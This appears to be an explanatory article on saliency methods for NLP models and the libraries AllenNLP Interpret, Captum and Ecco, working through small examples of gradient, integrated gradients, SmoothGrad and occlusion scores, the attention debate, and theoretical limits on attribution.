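# Gradient and perturbation saliency libraries for NLP models: AllenNLP Interpret, Captum and Ecco

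## How a model's prediction becomes a coloured sentence

Saliency methods estimate how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a neural network. Applied to text, they give every word a score, which software displays as a colour so that the highest-scoring words stand out. Between 2019 and 2021, three open-source libraries made these methods easily accessible to researchers in natural language processing (NLP): AllenNLP Interpret, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of California, Irvine; Captum, for models written in the PyTorch framework; and Ecco, for language models of the Transformer type, the design behind most current systems. This format is still in use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes one score per unit of text as the most common kind of highlight explanation, and cites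 recent work that adapts the methods to models that generate text.

### From a sentence to a prediction

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) ran the film review "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" through three small classifiers they had trained to recognise sentiment. The simplest was a recurrent network, which processes a text in order and updates a running summary at each step.

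Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Here every word is one token, so the sentence has nine tokens. Many later models split rarer words into several pieces, called subwords, and add marker tokens at the start and end of the text. A saliency method scores the subwords and markers too.

At this stage a token is only an entry number in the model's vocabulary. The model replaces each number with an embedding, a vector that represents the token. In Li and colleagues' classifiers an embedding had 60 dimensions, so the review became nine lists of 60 numbers. The network combined them into a single vector for the whole sentence, and a final layer turned that vector into logits, which are raw scores for each of the five classes, from very negative to very positive. The softmax function converts logits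 into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, and for this review it correctly predicted "very negative".

A model's logits can change substantially while its probabilities barely move. Hugging Face's online course lesson *Behind the pipeline* runs the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a two-class sentiment model and gets a probability of 0.9995 for "negative". With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, which here is about 7.5. If the gap shrank to 6, the probability would still be above 0.997. A method that tracks the gap would register a fall of a fifth, while one that tracks the probability would register almost no change.

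### What a gradient measures

Gradient methods estimate how much "hate" mattered by calculating how the logit would respond to a very small change in the input. A token can't change slightly, since it can only be removed or replaced with another token, such as "love". The methods therefore work on the token's embedding, where each of the 60 numbers can change by any amount.

For one token and one class, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per embedding dimension. Each number is the rate at which the class's logit would change if that dimension increased slightly. An entry of 3 means that raising the dimension by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the logit. Li and colleagues present this as a linear approximation in which the class score close to the actual embedding e is roughly w·e + b, where w is the gradient and b a constant. The approximation holds only near e because the network is far from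 linear. A slightly changed embedding usually corresponds to no word, and the gradient does not show what would have happened if the reviewer had left "hate" out.

Perturbation methods measure a token's effect directly by removing it or blanking it out, running the model again and recording the change in the output. PyTorch's introduction to Captum divides the library's algorithms into those that compute gradients and those that alter the input.

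### From numbers to colours

To colour a token, somebody has to choose a reduction, a rule for turning its sixty numbers into one attribution score. The choice can change both the size and the sign of the score. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has two dimensions with the values 0.2 and 0.4, and that the gradient for the predicted class is 3 and −4. One common reduction takes the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm), which is 5. Another multiplies each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and adds the results, which gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

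Both figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 5 is a sensitivity score, which measures how fast the output changes when the embedding changes. The −1 is a contribution score, which estimates how much of the output the token accounts for, relative to its absence. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, propose distinguishing the two, since a model can be sensitive to changes at a position where the current word contributes little.

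Colouring the scores can lose more information. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) reduces each gradient to its L2 norm, which is never negative, so its heatmap needs only one colour, from pale to dark. This heatmap doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. In the film review, "hate" presumably pushes the model towards "very negative" and "interesting" pushes against it, yet both could come out equally dark. Signed scores need two colours. *AI Interpretability Explorer*, a small public demonstration built on Captum, paints tokens green if they favour a chosen target and red if they count against it. Readers need to know the target to interpret these colours, because "hate" would be green when the target is the negative class. Signed sums can also cancel, so a token with large positive and large negative terms may end up near zero and look irrelevant.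 If the software scales its colours to the highest score in each sentence, some word is always the darkest, even when no word mattered much.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a heatmap that shades "hate" dark in a hostile review is plausible but may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider convincing but unfaithful explanations possibly the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

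Their central argument is that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anybody who knew how the model had reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also reject comparisons with words that annotators have marked as important, since those marks record what the model should have used.

Explanations can improve users' decisions even when they are false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every heatmap would be false. Sun treats this kind of benefit as a third property, utility.

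Researchers can test a heatmap by erasing its darkest words, which should change the prediction if the model relied on them. This test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. Ordinary language often violates this assumption. The "though" in the film review matters because of how it joins two clauses, which one colour per word cannot show.

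They also object to the habit of declaring a method unfaithful because of a counterexample. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, so counterexamples are easy to find. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### From images to text

The gradient heatmap came to NLP from computer vision. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to a deep image classifier by approximating it with a linear function around one image, using the gradient of the class score as the weights. They took absolute values and kept the largest across each pixel's colour channels, which gave a map of the image after a single backward pass. Occlusion, the main perturbation method in the libraries, comes from *Visualizing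 and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed.

A saliency map of a photograph can be checked against the position of the object in it, but most text has no such check, since a film review, for example, contains no outlined object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against the winner's 29.9 per cent, though their network had never been trained to locate objects.

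Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the technique to IMDB film reviews. They represented each word as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the word's entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by the table of embeddings selects the word's embedding, so the derivative with respect to the 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. This calculation is now called gradient × input.

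Denil and colleagues used the scores to pick sentences, then tested the choice by giving the extracts to a separate, simpler classifier. With about a fifth of the sentences, it reached 82.84 per cent accuracy, against 83.04 on full reviews and 73.20 on randomly chosen sentences. The extracts therefore kept the information about sentiment, but the test does not show whether the original network relied on those same sentences.

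A year later, Li and colleagues drew heatmaps with one row per word and one cell per embedding dimension, and coloured each cell by the absolute value of the gradient. For the short sentence "I hate the movie", all three of their classifiers gave "hate" high scores. For a longer review, the heatmap for the simple recurrent network put all the emphasis on "the plot is interesting" and almost none on "I hate the movie", although the network had classified the review as very negative. When they fed it the second clause alone, the network classified it as positive with high confidence, so the negative prediction must have depended on the first clause, contrary to the heatmap. Li and colleagues blamed the approximation, because first derivatives may be too crude for a strongly non-linear model.

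That error was easy to catch because the colours contradicted the prediction. When the colours are only surprising, it is easy to explain them away. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) contains a heatmap of a polite request in which "help" has far more weight than "please". The suggested reason is that requests on Wikipedia are essentially requests for help. That may be right, but the weights could also be an artefact of the method, and the heatmap can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

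### The dispute over attention

For some years, many NLP researchers used attention as a more convenient source of heatmaps. An attention component assigns a weight to every position in a text, with the weights summing to one, and passes a weighted average on to later layers. The model produces these weights as part of its prediction, so they need no extra computation, and there is exactly one per token.

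Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words behind a prediction. Their models were mostly bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and use gates to control what they retain. In one negative film review, the attention weights favoured "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that favoured "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, meaning it was still almost certain that the review was negative. The rank correlation between attention and gradient scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.37 across the IMDB reviews and about 0.1 in a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts. Simpler models that did not mix information between words had higher correlations, about 0.65 on both tasks. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention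 weights of trained classifiers and also found them a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into a finished model, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible. They found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, so results on those tasks can reveal little about what attention explains. On a news dataset, for example, fixing all the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

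For their own test, they trained complete models to make similar predictions with different, "adversarial" attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than before. They then used the weights to guide a simple network that saw each word without its context. On IMDB, the network's F1 score was 0.905 with the ordinary weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the ordinary weights carried information about which words matter. On a set of medical records about anaemia, however, the adversarial weights did just as well. The two camps disagreed partly because one wanted a unique account of the prediction and the other wanted an informative one. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, still describes the debate as unlikely to be settled soon.

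Bastings and Filippova, both at Google, thought that the dispute had skipped the question of why anyone should use attention to explain predictions at all. The goal in most papers was to find which input tokens mattered to a prediction, and the implied reader was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods exist for that purpose. They typically cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights come from one point inside it, where each position's vector may already contain information from its neighbours. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Researchers were also judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they might as well use the gradients.

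Bastings and Filippova's argument is strong as a case against attention for this goal and this user, but much weaker as a case for any particular saliency method. A method can aim at the right quantity and still fail to measure it, as Li and colleagues' misleading heatmap had already shown. Bastings and Filippova are careful not to endorse a specific method. They cite evidence that some are unreliable, and doubt that a list of scores for input tokens could ever fully explain a deep network's prediction. Neely and colleagues, in *Order in the Court* (2021), kept attention in their comparison of explanation methods but declined to defend its use.

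The single line of code also requires a model whose embeddings are easy to access and whose output is a single score. Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 that most code for explaining individual predictions dealt with images, worked for only one model or task, such as sentiment analysis, or offered only a few methods. The NLP tools they list include viewers for the attention weights of particular models and a program for attacking reading-comprehension systems. Developers with a different model had to rewrite the gradient code, and they reported that few developers looked at explanations at all. Researchers with a new method could not easily try it on more than one model.

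## What the five methods compute, and what theory says about their agreement

Together, the three libraries offer five basic methods for scoring tokens: the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG), SmoothGrad and occlusion. These methods measure different quantities, so they can rank the words of the same sentence differently even when the software has no errors. This can happen in a model with only three inputs.

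Suppose a review contains the words "truly great film" and each word's embedding is a single number: a = 4 for "great", b = 0.2 for "truly" and c = 1 for "film". The model's score for the positive class is

F = 2·min(a, 1) + 3b + c

where min(a, 1) is the smaller of a and 1. For this review the output is 2 + 0.6 + 1 = 3.6. The term for "great" grows until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, much as a classifier's response to praise might level off once a review is clearly positive. When all three numbers are zero, the output is zero too. This all-zero input will serve as the baseline, the input that stands for absent information.

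### The gradient and gradient × input

The vanilla gradient score of input i is the derivative of the output with respect to that input:

gradient score = ∂F/∂xᵢ

Software runs the model forward once to get the output, then uses the chain rule to work backward once through the layers to the embeddings. These two passes give the derivatives for every token. The scores are 3 for "truly", 1 for "film" and 0 for "great", although "great" supplies more than half of the output.

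The zero is correct for small changes, since moving a from 4 to 4.01 or 3.99 does not change the output. This is called saturation, where an input matters but its gradient is near zero because the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then flattens. The first term of F is twice that function.

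Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input itself:

gradient × input score = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

With real embeddings, this is the dot product that Denil and colleagues used. It still takes one forward and one backward pass. The scores are now 0, 0.6 and 1, so "film" comes first. "Great" stays at zero because its gradient is zero. The three scores add up to 1.6, which leaves 2 of the 3.6 points unexplained.

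In computer vision, researchers multiplied the gradient by the input to make heatmaps sharper. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the extra sharpness may come from the image rather than the model. They also note that if black is coded as 0, a heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it. Similarly, a token whose embedding is close to zero will get a small score even if the gradient there is steep.

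### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to deal with saturation. Their method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG score = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. At α = 0.1 the three inputs are 0.4, 0.02 and 0.1, and the derivative for "great" is 2. It stays at 2 until a reaches 1, at α = 0.25, and is 0 after that. Its average over the path is therefore 0.5, which multiplied by 4 gives a score of 2. The other two derivatives are constant, so "truly" and "film" keep their scores of 0.6 and 1, and "great" now ranks first.

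These scores add up to 3.6, exactly the output on the review minus the output on the baseline. That property is completeness:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that each score can count as a portion of the change in the output. Completeness also rules out the failure in the "great" example. If an input differs from the baseline in only one token and the outputs differ, that token must receive the whole difference.

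Software can't compute the integral exactly, so it adds up the gradients at m points along the line, which takes m forward and m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation system. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′). In the example, ten evenly spaced steps give "great" a score of 1.6 instead of 2, and a total of 3.2 instead of 3.6. With fifty steps, "great" scores 1.92.

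A correct total shows that the arithmetic is accurate, but it leaves open how to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the options with further conditions, or axioms:

- Two networks that produce the same output for every input should get the same scores, however their builders wired them.
- An input that never affects the output should score zero.
- If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores should be the same weighted sum of theirs.

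Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies these axioms as well as completeness. The straight line, which IG uses, is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. Averages over several paths can also meet this condition, but their scores can differ from IG's. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, IG gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs and averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that IG still rests on assumptions, because each later proof that singles it out fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

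For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is the zero vector. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that no real text has this representation. Using a different baseline changes the scores, sometimes a great deal.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a classifier that predicted the type of answer a question called for. The scores highlighted "how many" in questions with numerical answers, as a person would expect. They also highlighted the name "charles" in a yes/no question, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had learned an undesirable correlation. These hand-picked examples show how a developer might use the method, but they don't measure how often its scores are right.

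### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues were concerned with a different defect. Gradient heatmaps of images tend to look speckled, with isolated bright pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. They took a picture of a gazelle and changed it by amounts too small for a person to see. The network went on classifying it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. They concluded that the gradient at one exact point may be less meaningful than an average over nearby points, and proposed adding random noise to the input n times and averaging the gradients:

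SmoothGrad score = average of ∂F(x + noise)/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The method needs one forward and one backward pass for each of the n noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change in their heatmaps beyond 50 copies, and preferred a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

SmoothGrad can reduce saturation but doesn't remove it. With σ = 3, the example gives scores of about 0.32, 3 and 1. The derivative for "great" is 2 only when the noise pushes a below 1, which is one standard deviation below its value of 4. This happens in about 16 per cent of the copies, so the average is 0.32. More noise raises the score, but never above 1, because fewer than half of the copies can fall below a = 1. With σ = 1, only about one copy in 740 falls below that point, so the score from 50 copies is usually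 exactly zero.

The noise level is hard to choose for text, because embeddings, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that even for images, some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs, and calculates that these copies introduce up to 12.62 per cent additional noise.

The original case for SmoothGrad was also visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or IG. They had no correct answers to compare the maps with, and they acknowledged that the speckles might accurately describe what the network was doing. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, their inspection is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

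### Occlusion

Occlusion, the main perturbation method, sets one input to its baseline value and records the fall in the output:

occlusion score = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion needs T + 1 forward passes for a text of T tokens, one for the full text and one for each occluded token. It does not need gradients, so it works even when the user can only send texts to a model and read the outputs. In the example it gives 2, 0.6 and 1, the same as IG.

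The size of the removed piece also affects the attributions. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey squares of various sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject. With text, the corresponding choice is whether to remove a subword, a word or a phrase.

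The table below lists the five methods, with the scores in the order great, truly, film.

| Method | Formula | Model passes | Question answered | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | ∂F/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward | How fast does the output change when xᵢ changes slightly? | 0, 3, 1 |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward | How much would xᵢ add if the present rate held all the way from zero? | 0, 0.6, 1 |
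| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient on the line from x′ to x | m forward, m backward | How much of the change from the baseline goes to xᵢ when all inputs grow together? | 2, 0.6, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies | n forward, n backward | How fast does the output change, on average, in the region around the input? | 0.32, 3, 1 |
| Occlusion | F(x) − F(x with xᵢ = x′ᵢ) | T + 1 forward | How far does the output fall when only xᵢ is missing? | 2, 0.6, 1 |

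Three different words come first, depending on the method, and every score is a correct calculation on the same model and text.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad produce sensitivity scores, while the other three methods produce contribution scores. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks used in geoscience, distinguishes the two by their units. A sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a contribution is measured in units of output.

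The difference in units matters for text because the scale of an embedding is arbitrary. Suppose the designer of the example model had stored "truly" as 2 instead of 0.2 and reduced the weight from 3 to 0.3. The word would still add 0.6 to the output, so its contribution score would not change. But its gradient would drop from 3 to 0.3, and "film" would become the top word in the gradient heatmap.

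Ancona and colleagues show that the two kinds of score can rank inputs in opposite orders even in a very simple model. In their example, a person puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and their capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. Someone deciding where to invest another dollar should compare the rates, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, so the first ranks higher when explaining where the total came from.

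Most readers of a heatmap presumably want to know which words the prediction came from, so they need contributions. Sensitivities are more useful for finding where a small change would have the most effect. Attackers use them this way in image classification to construct adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make the classifier fail. A word can't be altered slightly in the same way, so a sensitivity score has a less direct meaning in text.

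### When the methods have to agree

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + k

The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, so the two sensitivity methods, gradient and SmoothGrad, both return wᵢ (SmoothGrad averages a constant). With a zero baseline, the three contribution methods all return wᵢxᵢ. Gradient × input and IG both multiply the constant derivative by xᵢ, and occlusion removes one term of the sum, which lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. With a nonzero baseline, IG and occlusion return wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) instead, while gradient × input still returns wᵢxᵢ.

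Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n, which a method has if the scores of any n inputs add up to the drop in the output when those inputs are removed together. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where n is the total number of inputs. Occlusion satisfies the property for n = 1 by construction. They prove that gradient × input, IG and occlusion satisfy it for every n only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, because one score per input cannot fully describe how inputs act in combination.

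They also measured how closely real models come to this ideal. For each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random sets of n features, removed each set and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores. On IMDB film reviews, every method they tested gave almost perfect correlations at nearly every n for a very shallow network, in which each word's contribution depended little on the other words. On networks that behaved less linearly, the correlations differed between methods. Occlusion was best at small n and became steadily worse as n grew.

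The shallow IMDB network is a useful demonstration but a poor guide to later language models, which combine tokens in many layers. How often the methods agree on such models has to be measured.

IG and occlusion agree in any model that adds up a separate function of each input, even if those functions are not linear. Both methods then return how much each input's own function changed from its baseline value. This is why they gave the same scores in the "great" example, although the function there levels off. If IG and occlusion disagree on a text while using the same baseline, and IG used enough steps, some tokens must be interacting. A gap between gradient × input and IG is less specific, since either interaction or saturation can produce it.

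Even complete agreement would not show that a highlighted word is related to sentiment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical association with the correct answer but help the model cancel interference in another input. For example, film reviews might use "great" either as praise or in the phrase "great white", in films about sharks. A linear model could give "great" a weight of 1 and "white" a weight of −1, so that the two cancel in "great white". All five methods would then give "white" a nonzero score, even though the word alone is unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. The score is faithful, because the model does use the word, and would mislead only a reader who took the heatmap as a list of words associated with bad reviews.

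### Redundant words and words that work together

IG and occlusion give different attributions when tokens interact. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference by rewriting occlusion as an average gradient, like IG. Occlusion averages the gradient as one input grows from zero to its full value while the others stay at theirs, whereas IG averages it as all the inputs grow together.

Occlusion and IG disagree on a model that outputs min(u + v, 1) when u = v = 1. The model could be a classifier for which one word of strong praise is enough, applied to a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant". Removing either word leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both words 0. Along IG's path, the output rises until both inputs reach one half and is flat after that, so IG gives each word 0.5.

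Now let the output be u·v, as in a classifier that reacts to "must see" but to neither word alone. Removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion scores each word 1. The derivative with respect to u is v, which averages 0.5 along IG's path, so IG again gives each word 0.5.

| Output for u = v = 1 | Occlusion | IG |
|---|---|---|
| min(u + v, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| u·v | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

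The output is 1 in both cases. The IG scores add up to 1 each time, while the occlusion scores add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. However, the occlusion scores correctly predict the effect of removing one word, and the IG scores do not. IG also gives the same scores in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them whether either word would have been enough or both were necessary. An occlusion heatmap distinguishes the two cases, but when either word is enough, it leaves "superb" and "brilliant" blank even though the model classified the review as positive because of them.

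Ancona and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a network that recognised handwritten digits. They removed pixels one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. The output changed faster at first when they followed occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels IG's ranking had the greater effect. They concluded that occlusion is better at finding the few most important features and IG at capturing the effect of many features together.

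### Five approximations of one model

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) fits the five methods and three others into one mathematical framework. In this framework, each method approximates the model with a linear function on a set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood, and the function's weights are the scores. The methods differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the approximation's error.

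For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood consists of copies of the input with normally distributed noise added. The best linear function is the one whose weights have the smallest average squared difference from the model's gradient on these copies. The mean minimises this difference, so the best weights are the mean gradient, which is the SmoothGrad score. As the noise shrinks to zero, the score approaches the vanilla gradient.

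IG follows from a neighbourhood in which the input is scaled down by random factors between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, differentiating with respect to those factors multiplies the gradient by the input, and the best weights are the IG scores for a zero baseline. If the factors stay close to 1, the weights are gradient × input. Occlusion's neighbourhood contains the versions of the input with one feature switched off, and its weights match the resulting changes in the output.

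In the "truly great film" example, the gradient scores describe the function 2 + 3b + c. This function matches the model exactly when a is at least 1, but is off by 2 if "great" is removed. The occlusion scores correctly predict the output for all eight ways of keeping or dropping the three words, but they fail for small changes. Dividing the score of 2 by a's value of 4 gives an effect of 0.5 for each extra unit of a, when the actual effect is zero.

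Han and colleagues use this framework to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any explanation that imitates the model well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error the best linear function would make over all possible inputs. The proof finds the input on which the explanation does worst, then builds a neighbourhood that stretches from the original text to that input. It assumes almost nothing about the model and applies to both discrete and continuous inputs. For a linear model, the lower bound on the error is zero, so the theorem places no limit on the explanation's accuracy.

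For text, this means that no method can be best for every purpose, and that we can't say which method is most accurate until we specify which changes to the input matter. Some methods may still be better than others for a given purpose. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may also contain only strange inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that the explanation fails on texts that people would write.

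Han and colleagues' advice on choosing a method is more debatable. They propose that a good method should recover the model's weights when the model is linear. With continuous inputs, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test, while the other three methods fail because they return wᵢxᵢ. But Ancona and colleagues regard wᵢxᵢ as the natural answer to how much each input contributed. The test effectively assumes that the user wants sensitivities, so a reader who wants to know how much "film" added to the output has little reason to accept it.

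They also warn that methods based on continuous noise are invalid for discrete inputs, and that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs in general. How far this affects text depends on what counts as the input. A token is discrete, its embedding is continuous, and its presence or absence is binary. Occlusion suits the binary case. In other cases, switching a feature off can show no effect even though the output depends on it, because a function such as a sine wave can be zero at both ends of an interval and vary in between. That could matter to somebody who plans to replace a word with another, but not to somebody who only wants to know what happens without it.

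The paper's experiments used two numerical tables, one on national life expectancy and one on home loans, and no text. On 100 test cases from each, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and IG, gradient × input and occlusion formed another group. Han and colleagues then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should have little effect if the ranking is good. The contribution methods did best when these features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added to them. A deletion test therefore favours methods that work by a similar kind of deletion.

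### What a complete score leaves open

The strongest negative result concerns methods that satisfy completeness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature moves slightly from its current value, for example whether the output would rise or fall. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. These methods include IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

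Three curves show the core of the argument. Suppose "great" is the only word, with a = 4, and the baseline is 0. Consider three possible models:

- 2·min(a, 1), which is flat at a = 4
- a/2, which is rising there
- min(2a, 10 − 2a), which is falling there

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at a = 4, so by completeness IG returns 2 for each. The user can't tell from this score whether increasing a slightly would leave the output unchanged, raise it or lower it, but can tell from the gradients at a = 4, which are 0, 0.5 and −2 respectively.

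The full theorem generalises this to show that, for any behaviour near the input and any value of the score, some model in the class has both. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as choosing between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", from the score alone. They consider the chance of a correct choice that is guaranteed whichever model in the class is the real one. The guaranteed chances when the output is rising and when it is falling add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

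The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and that the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

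This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the true slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test text. To find the correct answer, they shifted one feature up and down by up to a tenth of its range and observed the output. IG and SHAP were near chance in almost all cases. The gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also near chance on images.

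Han and colleagues show that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, though possibly one far from the input the user asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with their impossibility theorem, which shows that a complete and linear method can fail at that input itself.

For a text model, the theorem applies most directly to the numbers inside an embedding. A positive IG score for one dimension doesn't imply that increasing that dimension would increase the output. Readers of heatmaps are more likely to wonder what would happen if the word were removed or replaced. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proofs would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, though they don't work this out. If the proofs do carry over, the theorem would also cover replacing one word with another. In the three models above, replacing "great" with a word whose embedding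 is 3 would leave the output at 2, lower it to 1.5 or raise it to 4, depending on the model, and you can't tell which from the IG score of 2.

Their remark doesn't extend to deletion, because a word that is either present or absent has only two possible values. IG has a different weakness there, because its score need not match the effect of deleting a word, as the earlier example of redundant words shows. The theorem is also consistent with completeness, which means that the scores add up to a difference between two outputs. Nor does the theorem show that the gradient is reliable in general. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but it can miss a word's contribution entirely, as "great" shows.

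*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts Bilodeau and colleagues' result with its own impossibility proof, which it describes as bleaker because the failure occurs in extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, and suggests scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For "must see", that would mean one score for the phrase, which avoids splitting the credit between the two words, although somebody still has to choose the groups.

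*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion. It treats an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the functions that the model might be computing. Explanations of complex models don't do this unless the developer also vouches that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. By this standard, a heatmap would be of little use to an auditor who knows nothing else about the model.

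Bilodeau and colleagues offer one remedy: decide on the exact question, then query the model directly. This can take many runs when the features are continuous. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90 per cent of the time, whether a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by over 1 per cent, provided that the output can't change too steeply. Questions about words often need far fewer runs. Finding out what the model predicts without "great", or with "good" in its place, takes one more forward pass. Questions about combinations of words can again require many runs, since a 20-word review has more than a million possible subsets.

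## What AllenNLP Interpret, Captum and Ecco implemented

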